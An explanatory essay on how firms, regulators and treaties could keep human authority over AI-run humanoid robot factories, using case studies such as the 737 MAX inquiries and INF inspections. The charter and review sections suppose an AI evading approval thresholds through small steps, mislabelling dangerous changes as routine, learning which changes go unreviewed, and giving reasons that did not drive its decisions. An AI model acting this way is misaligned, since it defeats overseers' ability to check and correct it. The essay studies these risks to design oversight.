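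In late 2023, China's industry ministry issued guidance that called for mass production of humanoid robots by 2025 and a secure, reliable supply chain by 2027. In November 2025, a spokeswoman for the National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning agency, warned of a bubble, saying that China had more than 150 humanoid makers and needed to stop very similar products from flooding the market. The agency promised better rules for entering and leaving the industry but didn't give the makers quotas.

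Standards give the state some authority over robot design. A Chinese ministry committee published a national framework of humanoid standards in early 2026, covering the robots' computing, limbs, complete systems, uses, safety and ethics. Chinese law distinguishes mandatory standards from recommended ones, and most technical standards for robots are recommended. But a city's purchasing office or a subsidy scheme can require a recommended standard, which makes it hard for a maker to ignore. The maker then keeps formal authority over the design, but the officials who write the standard have some of the real authority.

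State money similarly affects how many robots companies build. In March 2025 the planning agency announced a national venture capital fund, which is meant to draw about a trillion yuan into advanced technologies over 20 years, and cities such as Beijing have their own robot funds. Local governments are also customers, because they pay for centres where humanoids generate training data. UBTech still sells so few full-size humanoids that a few orders of 200 robots each for such centres could account for a large part of its production, even though the orders don't set its total output.

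Owning a company gives a government more direct control. The city of Guangzhou controls the carmaker GAC, which showed a humanoid robot called GoMate in December 2024. China's company law requires the Communist Party organisation in a state-funded company to discuss major business decisions, which would presumably include building a large robot factory. If GAC's managers wanted to let an AI decide how many robots to make, they would need party officials to at least tolerate it, and no comparable American company has such officials. Governments outside China own companies' shares too. The American government took about a tenth of the chipmaker Intel in August 2025, but it agreed to vote with Intel's board on most matters.

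The Chinese government can also forbid companies to build factories. Since 2017 it has limited the country's aluminium smelting capacity to about 45 million tonnes a year, and a company that wants a new smelter generally has to retire old capacity or buy the right to replace it. No comparable limit exists for robots, but officials know how to count an industry's capacity, divide it among companies and stop unapproved plants. They could probably impose a similar limit on humanoid makers within a year or two if leaders decided there were too many robots, or that the wrong people or machines were deciding how many to build.

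Export controls can affect robot makers in other countries. In April 2025 China began to require licences for exports of several rare earths and magnets made with them. Musk said that month that the controls had affected Tesla's Optimus robot, whose actuators use such magnets, and that China wanted assurances that the magnets wouldn't be used for military purposes. Tesla's production therefore depended partly on what Chinese officials believed the robots were for. The controls were a stronger limit on how many robots Tesla could make than anything in American law at the time, although Tesla could weaken their effect by finding other magnets.

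### Who checks the number of robots

The table sets out the main instruments. It leaves out war, when governments usually give themselves much more power.

| Power | United States | European Union | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | Few federal rules for robots as such, except those the government buys | Machinery Regulation, with outside assessors for some learning systems | Standards, most of them recommended |
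| Process | Workplace safety law | AI Act for systems that manage workers, and national labour law | Labour law, and party organisations in state firms |
| Volume | Subsidies, tariffs, and allocation orders for defence needs | Mainly national site permits | State finance, ownership and purchases, with capacity limits available |
| Release | Priority orders, and limits on what agencies and contractors may use | Safety rules for sale, recalls and liability | Trial schemes and export licences |

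Perlo and colleagues support the first half of the claim in their review, but find the existing checks on robots weak even there. They conclude that rules written for older industrial robots fit badly with machines that are highly autonomous and keep learning, because a regulator can't assume that the robot it tested will behave the same way a year later. They list the concentration of economic and political power among the risks, and note that it could even enable a coup. Many of their recommendations concern the product, including compulsory testing and certification, industry standards and clearer liability. They also want plans for the wider economic effects. The review doesn't cover military robots or China, where governments are most involved in how many robots are produced.

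The second half of the claim has clear exceptions. A new factory nearly always needs permission from a local authority, and the application sometimes states how much the plant will make. In 2023 Tesla applied to expand its factory in Grünheide, a small town near Berlin, from 500,000 cars a year to a million. The factory is one of Europe's largest car plants. In February 2024 about 65 per cent of the few thousand residents who took part in a non-binding vote opposed the plan to clear more forest. The vote had some influence on the plant's size, and in May the local council approved a smaller version of the plan.

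But that influence came from concerns about trees and water. An official normally cannot legally refuse a factory permit on the ground that an AI recommended the factory. German law also requires the strictest environmental permits only for listed industrial activities. Robot assembly doesn't seem to be on the list, so a humanoid robot factory without a foundry or a large paint shop might face much lighter requirements. A company that faced objections could also build elsewhere, and American states regularly compete for factories.

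Weapons are a stronger exception. Under Germany's constitution, nobody may make weapons of war without the federal government's permission. The government must refuse a licence if it has reason to think the applicant is not reliable enough, and it can withdraw a licence it has granted. An official could plausibly ask whether a company is reliable if an AI runs its armed-robot plant and no manager can overrule it. This is probably the closest that present law comes to a check on who decides. It applies only to robots that count as weapons of war, which excludes an unarmed humanoid even if it could pick up a rifle.

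American drug law goes furthest in controlling how much is produced. Each year the Drug Enforcement Administration decides how much of certain controlled drugs, such as oxycodone, the country may produce, and gives each manufacturer a quota. Congress accepted that these drugs were useful but that making too much of them was dangerous in itself. No country sets such quotas for robots, and robots are very different from opioids. Still, the example shows that a democracy can routinely limit production by law for decades.

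Governments can already affect how many robots and factories companies build, through permits, subsidies, ownership and emergency orders. But they almost never check whether a person or an AI made the decision. The few rules that require a human decision-maker, such as Delaware's rule on directors and Article 14 of the EU AI Act, concern company boards or particular uses of AI.

Permits are also limited in practice because they mostly apply to buildings. An AI could raise output by running an existing plant day and night, with no night workers to consult. In many places, this would not require new planning permission because no new factory would be built.

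## Rules a company or regulator could set for an AI that runs production

A board that lets an AI run a robot plant can still put in writing which decisions the AI may make, who must approve the others, and when the AI's authority ends. A regulator could require companies to have such a document before they sell robots. No law in force requires one, so the best guides are other fields in which people delegate decisions to someone who knows more than they do.

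### Lessons from government agencies

Congress creates expert agencies because its members can't judge the safety of a reactor or a drug. It then has to control officials who know much more than it does and may lose sight of the purpose it gave them. *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?* (Caputo, 2025) looks for lessons in the American law that governs these agencies. The paper is about AI systems that help to regulate AI, but a board that delegates production to an AI has much the same problem.

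Congress can delegate power to an agency only if it gives the agency an "intelligible principle" to follow. American courts have accepted very loose principles, such as acting in the public interest, but a company should probably set stricter ones for its AI. If the company told the AI only to make better robots, the AI would decide what "better" means. A reviewer could check the AI's work against a more specific instruction, such as cutting the cost of a robot hand by 10 per cent without weakening its grip.

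An agency can decide what the courts call major questions only if Congress has clearly given it that power. Caputo suggests that people should likewise keep, or closely supervise, decisions such as where to set critical risk thresholds and how armed forces use autonomous AI. In a robot plant, building a second factory would be a major question, so an AI with authority over the schedule couldn't treat expansion as part of its job. Caputo also mentions a 2024 Supreme Court ruling that judges should no longer defer to an agency's own reading of the statute it works under. By analogy, the AI shouldn't interpret its own instructions. If they don't make clear whether a new motor counts as a safety change, a person should decide.

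Judges often can't tell whether an agency's decision is right, so they check whether it considered all the evidence and whether the reasons it gave were the ones it acted on. Agencies also have to announce new rules in advance, invite comments and respond to them, which brings in facts that their experts lack. A plant could do the same with planned changes by inviting comments from its technicians and customers. A cleaner, for example, may know that a thinner joint cover tears, even if no database records it.

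The comparison with an agency fails in several places, and Caputo calls his own analysis preliminary. An AI can write a persuasive reason for almost any decision, and that reason may have played no part in the decision. Officials do this too, but they leave memos and have colleagues who can testify under oath. Caputo hopes researchers will learn to examine an AI's reasoning better than anyone can examine an official's. Until they do, an AI's stated reasons are useful mainly because a reviewer can check the test results they cite.

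An agency also consists of many people, any of whom can refuse to help with something illegal. Many copies of one AI give much less protection, because whatever leads one copy to go along will probably lead the others to go along too. An agency may spend years on an important rule, which gives opponents time to go to court, whereas an AI could change thousands of parts before anyone could bring a case. The limits on what a delegate may decide therefore look more useful for a factory than the duty to give reasons.

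### A charter for an invented plant

Suppose a plant makes 1,000 humanoids a month and its AI proposes 4,000 design changes a week, most of them small adjustments to parts and software. The board could delegate authority to the AI for six months on these terms:

| Power | What the AI may settle alone | When a person must approve | Who approves | If no answer comes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Design | Changes that keep grip, speed and weight within 5 per cent of the last design a person approved | Larger changes, and any change to a safety function or to how the robot obeys a stop command | Chief engineer | The old design stays in production |
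| Process | Order of work, tool settings, and orders to existing suppliers of up to $10 million a week in total | Larger orders, new suppliers of safety parts, and night or weekend shifts | Plant manager | The last approved plan continues, and the request goes to a deputy after 24 hours |
| Volume | Output of up to 1,000 robots a month | Higher output, or any spending on new production machinery | Board | The ceiling stays, and the request lapses after 30 days |
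| Release | Delivery dates for approved batches, customers and uses | Every batch of robots, every software update for robots already sold, and every new customer or use | Release officer | The robots stay in the warehouse, and nobody sends the update |

Each power has an *approval gate*, a point at which work stops until a named person or body consents. If nobody answers, nothing changes. This is level 5 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale; at level 6, silence counts as consent. The charter would need one exception, for emergencies. The AI should be able to stop a robot or an assembly line without asking, but only a person should be able to restart it. A mistaken restart could sever someone's finger, which is worse than the output lost to a needless stop.

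An AI can get past a threshold in small steps, even without meaning to evade it. If the charter allowed any single change of up to 5 per cent, 20 increases of 2 per cent each would make the robot's grip 49 per cent stronger, and the chief engineer would never see a request. The table therefore measures each change against the last design a person approved, and the purchasing limit covers a whole week's orders.

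The chief engineer and the release officer have to be different people, because an engineer who has promised the new hand by a certain date has a reason to judge it safe in time. The board should appoint the release officer, and the chief engineer shouldn't be able to dismiss her or set her pay. The company also shouldn't give the release officer's job to a second copy of the AI that designed the hand, because the copy might share the original's weaknesses, as the two AIs in Anthropic's shop seemed to share theirs.

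### How much people can check

If a person spent two hours on each of the 4,000 weekly changes, the plant would need 8,000 hours of review a week, or 200 full-time reviewers. At $150,000 each, they would cost $30 million a year, or $2,500 for each of the 12,000 robots the plant makes. This would add only 2.5 per cent to the price of a $100,000 humanoid, but nearly double the price of the cheapest ones. The company would also have to find 200 good engineers, and more whenever the AI got faster.

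It could instead check a random tenth of the changes, which would take 20 reviewers. Each harmful change would then have a 90 per cent chance of going undetected. If the AI made 20 harmful changes, the chance that all of them went undetected would be 0.9²⁰, or about 12 per cent. These figures assume that reviewers recognise every harmful change they check. If they miss three in ten, the chances rise to 93 and 23 per cent.

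Sampling therefore works well for catching repeated problems, such as an AI that keeps choosing bolts that are slightly too weak, but poorly for catching a single change that disables the stop button. Someone other than the AI also has to choose the sample, and only after the AI has submitted its changes. Otherwise, the AI could learn which changes nobody will read.

Sorting the changes by risk would let the same 30 people thoroughly review every change the company knew to be dangerous. Suppose 2 per cent of the changes, or 80 a week, affect safety. Twenty reviewers could spend ten hours on each. The other ten could check one in 20 of the remaining 3,920 changes, spending two hours on each one they checked.

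But a dangerous change that the AI labelled as routine would escape review 95 per cent of the time, so safety would depend more on the label than on the review. People could check the label on every routine change. At five minutes each, this would take about eight more reviewers, though five minutes may be too short to notice that a change described as harmless affects safety. Something very similar happened at Boeing.

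### What the 737 MAX inquiries found

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) requires separate approvals for an aircraft's design, its production and the release of each finished aircraft. According to Aero Corner's *FAA Will Let Boeing Resume Certifying Its Own 737 MAX and 787*, the FAA has never had enough inspectors to clear every aircraft itself. For decades it has let manufacturers' employees do part of the work on its behalf. About 1,500 Boeing employees had this role. The FAA meant to delegate familiar, low-risk work and keep whatever was new or critical to safety. Under this system, only one passenger died on US airlines between 2010 and 2018.

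Then two new Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a faulty sensor caused software called MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly until the pilots lost control. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), written by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, gives the most detailed account of how the FAA came to approve the plane.

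In 2013 the FAA delegated 28 of 87 certification tasks to Boeing. By November 2016, four months before it approved the 737 MAX, it had delegated 79 of 91. The FAA initially kept responsibility for the MCAS safety documents but later delegated those too.

Boeing didn't classify MCAS as critical to safety, a classification that would have brought closer scrutiny. In 2013 its staff worried that presenting MCAS as a new function might mean more certification work and pilot training. They decided to describe it to outsiders as an addition to an existing system, and a Boeing employee who represented the FAA agreed. Boeing has since pointed out that the team kept the name MCAS, but the meeting's record shows that it kept the name for internal use.

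Other FAA representatives at Boeing knew about a simulator test in which a company pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated by mistake. Federal guidance assumed that pilots would respond within four seconds. The pilot found the result "catastrophic". The committee found no evidence that any of the four representatives who knew about the test told the FAA, and no rule required them to. In a Boeing survey from 2016, 39 per cent of the representatives who responded perceived undue pressure, and 29 per cent worried about what would happen if they reported it.

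The FAA office that oversaw these 1,500 people had about 45 staff, including 24 engineers, so each engineer had more than 60 representatives to watch. Boeing managers also acted as intermediaries between the representatives and the FAA's specialists, partly so that the specialists would have fewer questions to answer. This made the specialists less likely to hear about a problem informally.

Experts from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities found another weakness. Their report for the Joint Authorities Technical Review, *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), concluded that the FAA's rules for modified aircraft worked for separate changes but missed their cumulative effects. MCAS, for example, began as a fairly mild system for certain high-speed turns, and Boeing later made it much more forceful and extended it to low speeds. This weakness matters even more for an AI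 that makes thousands of small changes. A robot maker could guard against it by having people review the whole robot every few months, however small the changes had been.

The Department of Transportation's inspector general found in 2021 that the FAA had seriously misunderstood MCAS, the flight-control software on Boeing's 737 MAX, even though the FAA and Boeing had followed the established process. A robot company could also follow all the rules in its charter and still release a dangerous machine.

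The inquiries differ on whether the FAA had simply delegated too much. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure thought it had. The international experts, quoted in AVweb's *Review Panel*, wrote that with adequate oversight the extent of delegation "does not in itself compromise safety", and the earlier safety record supports them. But two dozen engineers could hardly oversee that much delegated work adequately, so in practice the two views are close.

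These findings suggest two additions to the hypothetical plant's charter. Only the board should be able to widen the AI's authority, so that an overworked chief engineer can't hand her safety reviews to the AI one at a time. Everyone who reviews the AI's work should also be required to report safety concerns directly to an outside auditor, even if nobody has broken a rule.

The auditor of a robot plant would need to see more than finished paperwork. In 2015 the department's watchdog reported that the FAA's checks on its delegates often turned up minor matters such as clerical errors. Two years later, unions for FAA engineers and inspectors warned that audits after certification would seldom find unsafe features, and that many aircraft would already be carrying passengers by then. Before the robots leave the warehouse, the auditor should therefore see the designs the AI rejected, the requests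 people refused and the injury reports.

### Ceilings, expiry dates and revocation

In January 2024 a panel blew off an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX in flight, and the FAA limited Boeing's output of the model to 38 aircraft a month. According to Fortune (2025), the FAA raised the limit to 42 in October 2025, after its inspectors reviewed the production lines. Aero Corner reports that the FAA has since let production climb toward 47.

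A regulator can enforce an output ceiling just by counting units, without understanding the design. A ceiling can also reduce output less than it seems to. Boeing's production in 2024, for example, was well below the limit.

A limit on a robot plant should cover machinery as well as output. Otherwise the AI could install enough equipment for 5,000 robots a month while making only 1,000, and be ready to make the full 5,000 as soon as someone lifted or ignored the limit. The charter's rule on night shifts matters for the same reason, since the line at Liuzhou could raise its output several times over without new machines.

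An expiry date ends the AI's authority unless someone renews it. The FAA renewed Boeing's right to do certification work for three years from June 2025. A fixed term helps when the people in charge can't agree. If the committee's vote in *AI 2027* had been a tie, an open-ended permission to use the suspect model would presumably have stayed in force, while a fixed-term one would have ended on its expiry date. Three years would be too long for an industry that doubled every year, because there would be eight times as many robots at each renewal as at the last. Even a six-month term gives little protection if the board renews the charter without discussion.

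A right of revocation would let the company or regulator end the AI's authority early. The FAA stopped letting Boeing issue airworthiness certificates, the final approval for each aircraft, for the 737 MAX in 2019 and the 787 in 2022. It returned this right in stages. From September 2025, Boeing and the FAA issued certificates for some of the aircraft in alternating weeks. The FAA (2026) reported that over eight months quality was similar whoever issued the certificates, and it fully restored Boeing's right on 20 July 2026.

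The FAA could take this work away because its own inspectors could do it. A robot company could keep the same ability by running one shift in 20 without the AI. If output halved on those shifts, total production would fall by 2.5 per cent. The board would also learn whether production could continue if it used its right to revoke the AI's control.

A robot plant could also alternate weeks between human planners and the AI. The comparison would show whether the AI's ordinary work was worse than the planners', but not whether it sometimes made a disastrous mistake. An AI that made one every 200 weeks on average would have about a 92 per cent chance of making none in 17 weeks.

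### A named person for each batch of medicine

EU law makes one named individual, the qualified person, responsible for releasing medicines. Under a 2001 directive, this person must certify each batch in a register before the company can sell it, according to the training manual *Batch Confirmation Certification & Release by a Qualified Person within the EU*. GMP-Verlag's *What are the responsibilities of the Qualified Person* says she must ensure that the company made and checked the batch in line with national law, the medicine's marketing authorisation and good manufacturing practice, the official rules on quality.

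The European Commission's *Annex 16* (2015), the detailed guidance on her role, requires her to see to a few duties personally but lets her rely on other people and the company's quality systems for many more. When she relies on them, according to *The new Annex 16 is coming into Force*, she needs "on-going assurance that this reliance is well founded". The release officer at the robot plant could likewise rely on the tests of a robot's hand without repeating them, while regularly checking that the test rigs worked and that the AI's reports matched the rigs' own records.

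Checking robots at release would take far fewer people than reviewing designs, and probably fewer than a serious human check at any other stage. If the plant released its robots in batches of 50, the release officer would have 20 batches a month, or about one every working day. A small team could examine each batch properly.

A robot is harder to certify than a pill in one respect, because its software can be updated after it is sold. The charter therefore treats an update as a new release, and an update for 10,000 robots deserves more attention than a batch of 50.

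A qualified person often works for the manufacturer, so she can face the same kind of pressure as the FAA's representatives at Boeing. But the duty is hers personally, and EU countries can suspend her once they open proceedings against her for neglecting it. If her manager wants a doubtful batch shipped, she can reply that shipping it would risk her career. This probably makes it easier to refuse, though a manager can still make her life unpleasant.

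European officials are deciding how much of the work in medicine factories AI may do. In 2025 the European Commission consulted on a draft called Annex 22, which said that manufacturers shouldn't use generative AI, including language models, for critical tasks. According to GMP-Verlag's *Annex 22*, the European Medicines Agency is reassessing that position and held a workshop on the annex in the summer of 2026. GMP-Verlag reports elsewhere that many commenters wanted rules based on the risk of each use instead of a ban on particular technologies. Scilife, a software vendor, says that the agency aims to deliver a final text in the last quarter of 2026.

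A ban on a type of software may soon look arbitrary, as the critics say. But rules based on risk require someone to decide which uses are risky, and a manufacturer that wants to use its AI has an obvious interest in calling that use low-risk. Boeing's description of MCAS is a good reason to leave that decision to an outsider.

### Delay, trust and competition

Careful review can be slow. In August 2026 the FAA approved the 737 MAX-7 after almost a decade. According to the FAA (2026), its own staff had performed or directly reviewed much of the novel and safety-critical work. Some of that time was useful, because the FAA required Boeing to redesign an anti-ice system that could overheat the engine inlet and weaken the structure around it.

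Most changes at the robot plant wouldn't need anyone's approval. The greater danger is that the rest will pile up. If the reviewers can handle 80 safety changes a week and the AI submits 100, more than 1,000 will be waiting after a year, which is 13 weeks' work. Managers would be tempted to raise the thresholds for review. They could instead make the AI submit only its 80 most useful proposals each week, or hire five more reviewers.

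Reviewers may also come to rely on the AI, both because of automation bias and because it is usually right. The company could require them to calculate the main safety figures before they see the AI's recommendation, which is one reason to allow ten hours for each change. It could also plant faulty designs in the queue, as suggested earlier, and suspend the AI's right to propose safety changes if reviewers caught fewer than, say, four in five.

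These measures would fail if the AI's designs became too complicated for any engineer to understand. The company could then refuse such designs and accept a worse robot. If it approved them anyway, it should stop describing the chief engineer's signature as human control.

The last objection is that rivals may not follow the same rules. Skipping review would save them little, since the plant's 38 reviewers would cost $5.7 million a year, or $475 per robot. Separate holders, expiry dates and a release officer would also be cheap, and a company that sells to hospitals or carmakers might recover the cost by advertising these measures.

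A single company can realistically adopt the gates on design and release by itself, but a lasting ceiling on output probably needs a government to enforce it, and more than one government if the robots' main competitors are foreign. If the plant could sell 2,000 robots a month, a limit of 1,000 would cost the company half its sales, and the board that set the limit could lift it at the next meeting. A regulator could hold every company in a country to a ceiling, but it couldn't bind factories abroad, and its own government might exempt a special production zone.

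## Limits and inspections agreed between states

A country that put a ceiling on its own robot production could find itself outgrown by one that didn't. Scott Alexander's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) gives an example in which the American economy grows by 150 per cent a year and the Chinese economy by 100 per cent. If they start at the same size, the American economy multiplies by 2.5 each year and the Chinese by 2, so after ten years the ratio between them is

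(2.5 ÷ 2)¹⁰ = 1.25¹⁰ ≈ 9.3.

Alexander thinks a country with an economy nine times larger could easily crush its rival. But the faster economy would be only 25 per cent larger after one year and would take a little over three years to become twice the size of the slower one, so the slower country would have time to copy whatever the faster one was doing. The growth rates are harder to believe than the ninefold gap, since over the decade the slower economy would grow 1,024-fold and the faster one about 9,500-fold.

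A strict national ceiling could open a wide gap between countries much sooner. If two countries started with the same number of robots, and one let its stock grow by 10 per cent a year while the other's doubled every year, the second would have about 20 times as many after five years. The first government would probably drop its ceiling well before then, unless it could persuade the other to adopt one too.

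### Growth inside monitored zones

Alexander was introducing the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario that Kokotajlo and his colleagues published in July 2026. *AI 2027* was a forecast, but this is a recommendation. Kokotajlo told Lawfare that it simply assumes the American government does what he and his co-authors advise. They still try to make other governments behave realistically, which includes cheating when it pays. The plan has five main steps:

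1. The United States and China take joint control of the supply of new AI chips and track down the existing ones. The authors estimate that they could find 98.5 per cent.
2. The chips go into licensed data centres, where each country can send auditors to check on the other.
3. Both countries raise the permitted level of AI together, then stop in the mid-2030s at systems about as good as the best human experts.
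4. As AI and robots speed up the economy, governments hold growth to about one doubling a year by limiting computing power and robots.
5. Governments confine AI-assisted growth to special economic zones, which all the parties monitor closely.

The fourth step addresses Alexander's example. If both economies may double each year but grow no faster, the ratio between them stays the same. The zones let each government check that the others are obeying the limit. In *AI 2027*, by contrast, governments used such zones to free AI-run factories from regulation.

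In a July 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Kokotajlo describes the limit as a kind of cap-and-trade, in which a government issues a fixed number of permits and companies trade them. A country with 2 million robots might issue permits for 2 million more over the next year. The state would then hold much of the authority over how many robots are built, and each company would decide only how many permits to buy. An AI could make that decision, since a cap on robots doesn't require a human to run the factory.

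The permits would bring governments a lot of money, which Kokotajlo wants them to pay out to citizens. But the permits would also give companies a strong reason to cheat. By Davidson and Hadshar's figures, a robot that costs $100,000 to make does $240,000 worth of work in a year. A buyer could pay $140,000 for the permit and still break even within a year, so each undeclared robot could save its owner up to $140,000. The saving would shrink as robots became common and their work became cheaper, but inspectors would have to deal with cheating from the start.

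*Introducing Plan A* doesn't say who would admit a factory to a zone. According to 80,000 Hours, each country would regulate its own companies while the others verified what those companies were doing, so the host government would presumably admit the factory and foreign inspectors would monitor it. Under that arrangement, if China admitted a plant that made warehouse robots but could switch to military drones within a week, American inspectors could report the danger but couldn't veto the decision.

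*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, objects mainly to how the scenario settles disputes between states. When Chinese and American regulators disagree about a new training method, the American president telephones Xi Jinping, and they bargain, threaten and yell until they reach a compromise. The critic argues that states sign agreements partly to avoid settling disputes this way. Kokotajlo replied that his team had debated how much structure to impose, that even a loose arrangement would improve on the present one, and that he would accept a better design if offered one. His reply is reasonable for a few disputes a year about large data centres, but presidents couldn't settle disputes about thousands of factories by telephone.

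The plan's protection against a collapse of the agreement would also work poorly for robots. After the signing, each country would build its new data centres where the other could destroy them without starting a war. The United States might build in Mongolia and China in Canada. Kokotajlo wants both sides to return to roughly the computing power they had before the agreement if it breaks down. But if the number of robots doubled every year for ten years, there would be 1,024 times as many, already at work all over both countries. Destroying the data centres would disable some of them, but XPeng says its IRON robot can run its AI model on its own chips. Each government could hold an off switch for the other's robots, though few governments would give a rival that much control over machines in their hospitals and power stations.

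One commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement suggested that a large robot fleet would make cheating easier, because a secret project with a superior AI could connect that AI to existing robots and drones. If there were few robots, the project would have to build them first, and other countries would probably notice. A cap of one doubling a year does little to reduce this danger, because it still allows a huge fleet within a decade.

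### Whether limits on chips would reach factories

It may be easier to restrict the AI than the factories. A few companies design nearly all advanced AI chips and a few plants make them, whereas China alone has more than 140 makers of humanoid robots. In November 2025, four researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that wants to stop the development of superintelligence, drafted a treaty that relies on this difference. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. The researchers think an American pause without China might gain only about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up.

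The proposed treaty would limit the number of arithmetic operations that a developer uses to train a model. The coalition would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, require approval and monitoring for those between 10²² and 10²⁴, and leave smaller ones unrestricted. The ban would prevent developers from repeating the training of some models that were already public in 2025, such as DeepSeek-R1, which took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations. Governments would also prohibit research that advances towards superintelligence or makes compliance with the treaty harder to verify. Inspectors would interview researchers and protect whistleblowers.

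Many robot makers could work under these limits. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations for each parameter (an adjustable number in the model) and each word fragment or similar unit of data. A control model with 3 billion parameters, trained from scratch on 100 billion units, would need

6 × (3 × 10⁹) × 10¹¹ = 1.8 × 10²¹ operations,

so its maker wouldn't have to ask anyone. A model with 7 billion parameters and a trillion units would need 4.2 × 10²² and therefore approval.

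The treaty would also let people keep using existing AI. Monitors would check whether chips were running old models or training new ones, and using an old model to schedule a robot plant would be allowed. How much control a company could sensibly give such a model would depend on how capable models were when governments signed. A treaty signed in late 2025 would have frozen AI at about the level of the Claude models that ran Anthropic's office shop. Scher and colleagues want development to stop before anyone builds an AGI that can automate AI research. If it did, there might be no AGI to put in charge of robot production, but a treaty signed after such an AGI was built would leave it in place.

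Plan A leaves a larger gap, since it deliberately allows AI as good as top experts and makes it widely available. Such a system could run a factory, perhaps without many chips. Suppose a country had 10 million AI chips and hid 1.5 per cent of them, which is Plan A's estimate of the share that would go missing. If planning for one plant took 100 chips, the hidden 150,000 could run 1,500 plants. A company with a legal factory could use AI openly, because serving customers is a permitted use of the chips.

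Chip records might still help inspectors count robots, because every autonomous robot needs a computer. But XPeng puts the same chips in its cars, so a delivery of 30,000 chips to the company would reveal little about its robot output. Limits on chips also would not stop a government from building robots quickly under human managers. Denain and Rivière assume human managers in their estimate of how fast humanoid output could grow.

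### Inspectors at the factory gate

The United States and the Soviet Union once let each other's inspectors live beside their missile plants. Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty in December 1987. It banned both countries' ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. A plant at Votkinsk, west of the Urals, had assembled one of the banned missiles, the SS-20. It was still making the SS-25, a permitted long-range missile whose first stage looked much like the SS-20's. The Americans wanted to be sure no SS-20s left the plant disguised as SS-25s.

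The treaty therefore allowed up to 30 American inspectors to watch Votkinsk around the clock. The same number of Soviet inspectors could watch a plant in Magna, Utah, that had made rocket motors for a banned American missile. Both groups worked at the gates and around the perimeter but had no right to enter the workshops. They could examine vehicles big enough to carry a banned missile. At Votkinsk the Americans also had an X-ray machine for railway wagons and could look inside a limited number of opened missile canisters each year.

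American inspectors at the Soviet missile plant in Votkinsk couldn't stop a shipment. In March 1990, during a dispute about the X-ray machine, the plant sent missiles out over their objections, and diplomats had to settle the matter. But the monitoring continued through the collapse of the Soviet Union and until 2001, the full 13 years that the INF Treaty allowed. The treaty itself ended in 2019, when the United States withdrew after accusing Russia of deploying a banned cruise missile. Even if monitoring at Votkinsk under the treaty had continued until then, it wouldn't have detected that missile, which was made elsewhere.

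A robot plant would be much harder to watch this way. Missiles are long and heavy, and they have no civilian buyers. UBTech's new Walker is the size of a person, so several would fit in a van, and its arms come off. The permitted number of SS-20s was zero, so finding one proved a violation. Under Plan A, a country could legally make millions of robots. Inspectors would need an accurate national total, and finding a particular robot would prove a violation only if it lacked a permit.

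Staffing alone would make factory inspections difficult. Thirty inspectors at each of 140 Chinese humanoid makers would come to 4,200 people, even if each company had only one plant. Governments could reduce this number by inspecting only large plants, but then a company could spread production among small ones. Registering each robot would probably work better than posting inspectors at factory gates. If every legal robot had a registered serial number and needed a code from the registry to start, inspectors could check robots in use as well as those leaving a factory. But a state could secretly build an army of robots that start without a code, so the registry would be more useful against companies than against the governments that run it.

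Even an exact count of robots wouldn't show who was in charge. Inspectors could learn that a plant made 12,000 robots last year without learning whether its board or its AI chose the number. To find out, they would need the AI's proposals, the approvals that people signed and the requests they refused, as the auditor in the earlier charter would. Those records would also reveal the company's designs and customers. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) identifies this trade-off between transparency and security as a basic difficulty in verifying agreements about AI, along with the uneven burden of proving a negative. A company could easily show that a factory has a human manager, but it would be much harder to prove that no AI effectively makes the manager's decisions.

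### Why governments might refuse

Most factory robots weld cars or move boxes, so a cap would mostly restrict ordinary business. Kokotajlo replies that the cap would still permit faster growth than any country has known. "We’re not exactly de-growthers," he told Semafor. This is a good answer to people who fear stagnation, but it doesn't settle which factories belong in the zones. UBTech's plant at Liuzhou already uses software to schedule work and check quality. If that counts as AI-assisted growth, much of modern manufacturing would have to move into a zone, but if it doesn't, companies have a reason to describe their AI as scheduling software. A threshold based on output, such as 1,000 robots a month, would be cruder but harder to dispute.

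Companies would also worry about who could read their plans. The LessWrong critic says that governments would get physical access to nearly all use of AI, with only a small share exempt from record-keeping. 80,000 Hours reports that data centres serving customers would remain private. Kokotajlo told the critic that the plan would still work if it exempted a much larger share. A wider exemption would protect a robot maker's designs but make it harder to find out what the company's AI was deciding.

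Robot parts come from scattered suppliers, some of them mostly outside the industry, such as a maker of heated towel rails that also supplies joint parts. A treaty could instead count finished robots, or a part that few companies make well, such as the precision reducer. The commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement who discussed cheating also trusted governments much more to control chips and the machines that make them than to judge new training methods, because chips and machines are physical objects. Robots are physical objects too, but their supply is less concentrated than that of the most advanced chip-printing machines, which only one company makes. The supply of reducers is somewhere in between, and other industries also buy them in large numbers.

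Sovereignty is a more serious obstacle when factories supply the military. Friedman argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that a shared fear of disaster doesn't settle who keeps the lead or who inspects sites linked to the armed forces. He thinks access to American research would attract China but is what Washington would be least likely to grant. Votkinsk shows that rivals can accept inspectors at a military plant, but those inspectors were checking for a weapon that both sides had agreed to give up. No government has offered to give up military robots, and if the treaty exempted the factories that make them, it would not cover the robots that rivals fear most.

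Kokotajlo says the two sides could trade concessions until both were satisfied. In the scenario, the United States gives up its lead in algorithms but secures a lasting advantage in computing power. Robots could complicate the trade because China is ahead in them. In 2025, its factories installed about nine times as many industrial robots as American factories did. A rule that let each country double its numbers of robots and chips every year would preserve both countries' leads. Kokotajlo thinks the side that is falling behind usually has more reason to want a deal. Here each side is ahead in one area and behind in the other, which could make a deal easier or convince both governments that they will win without one.

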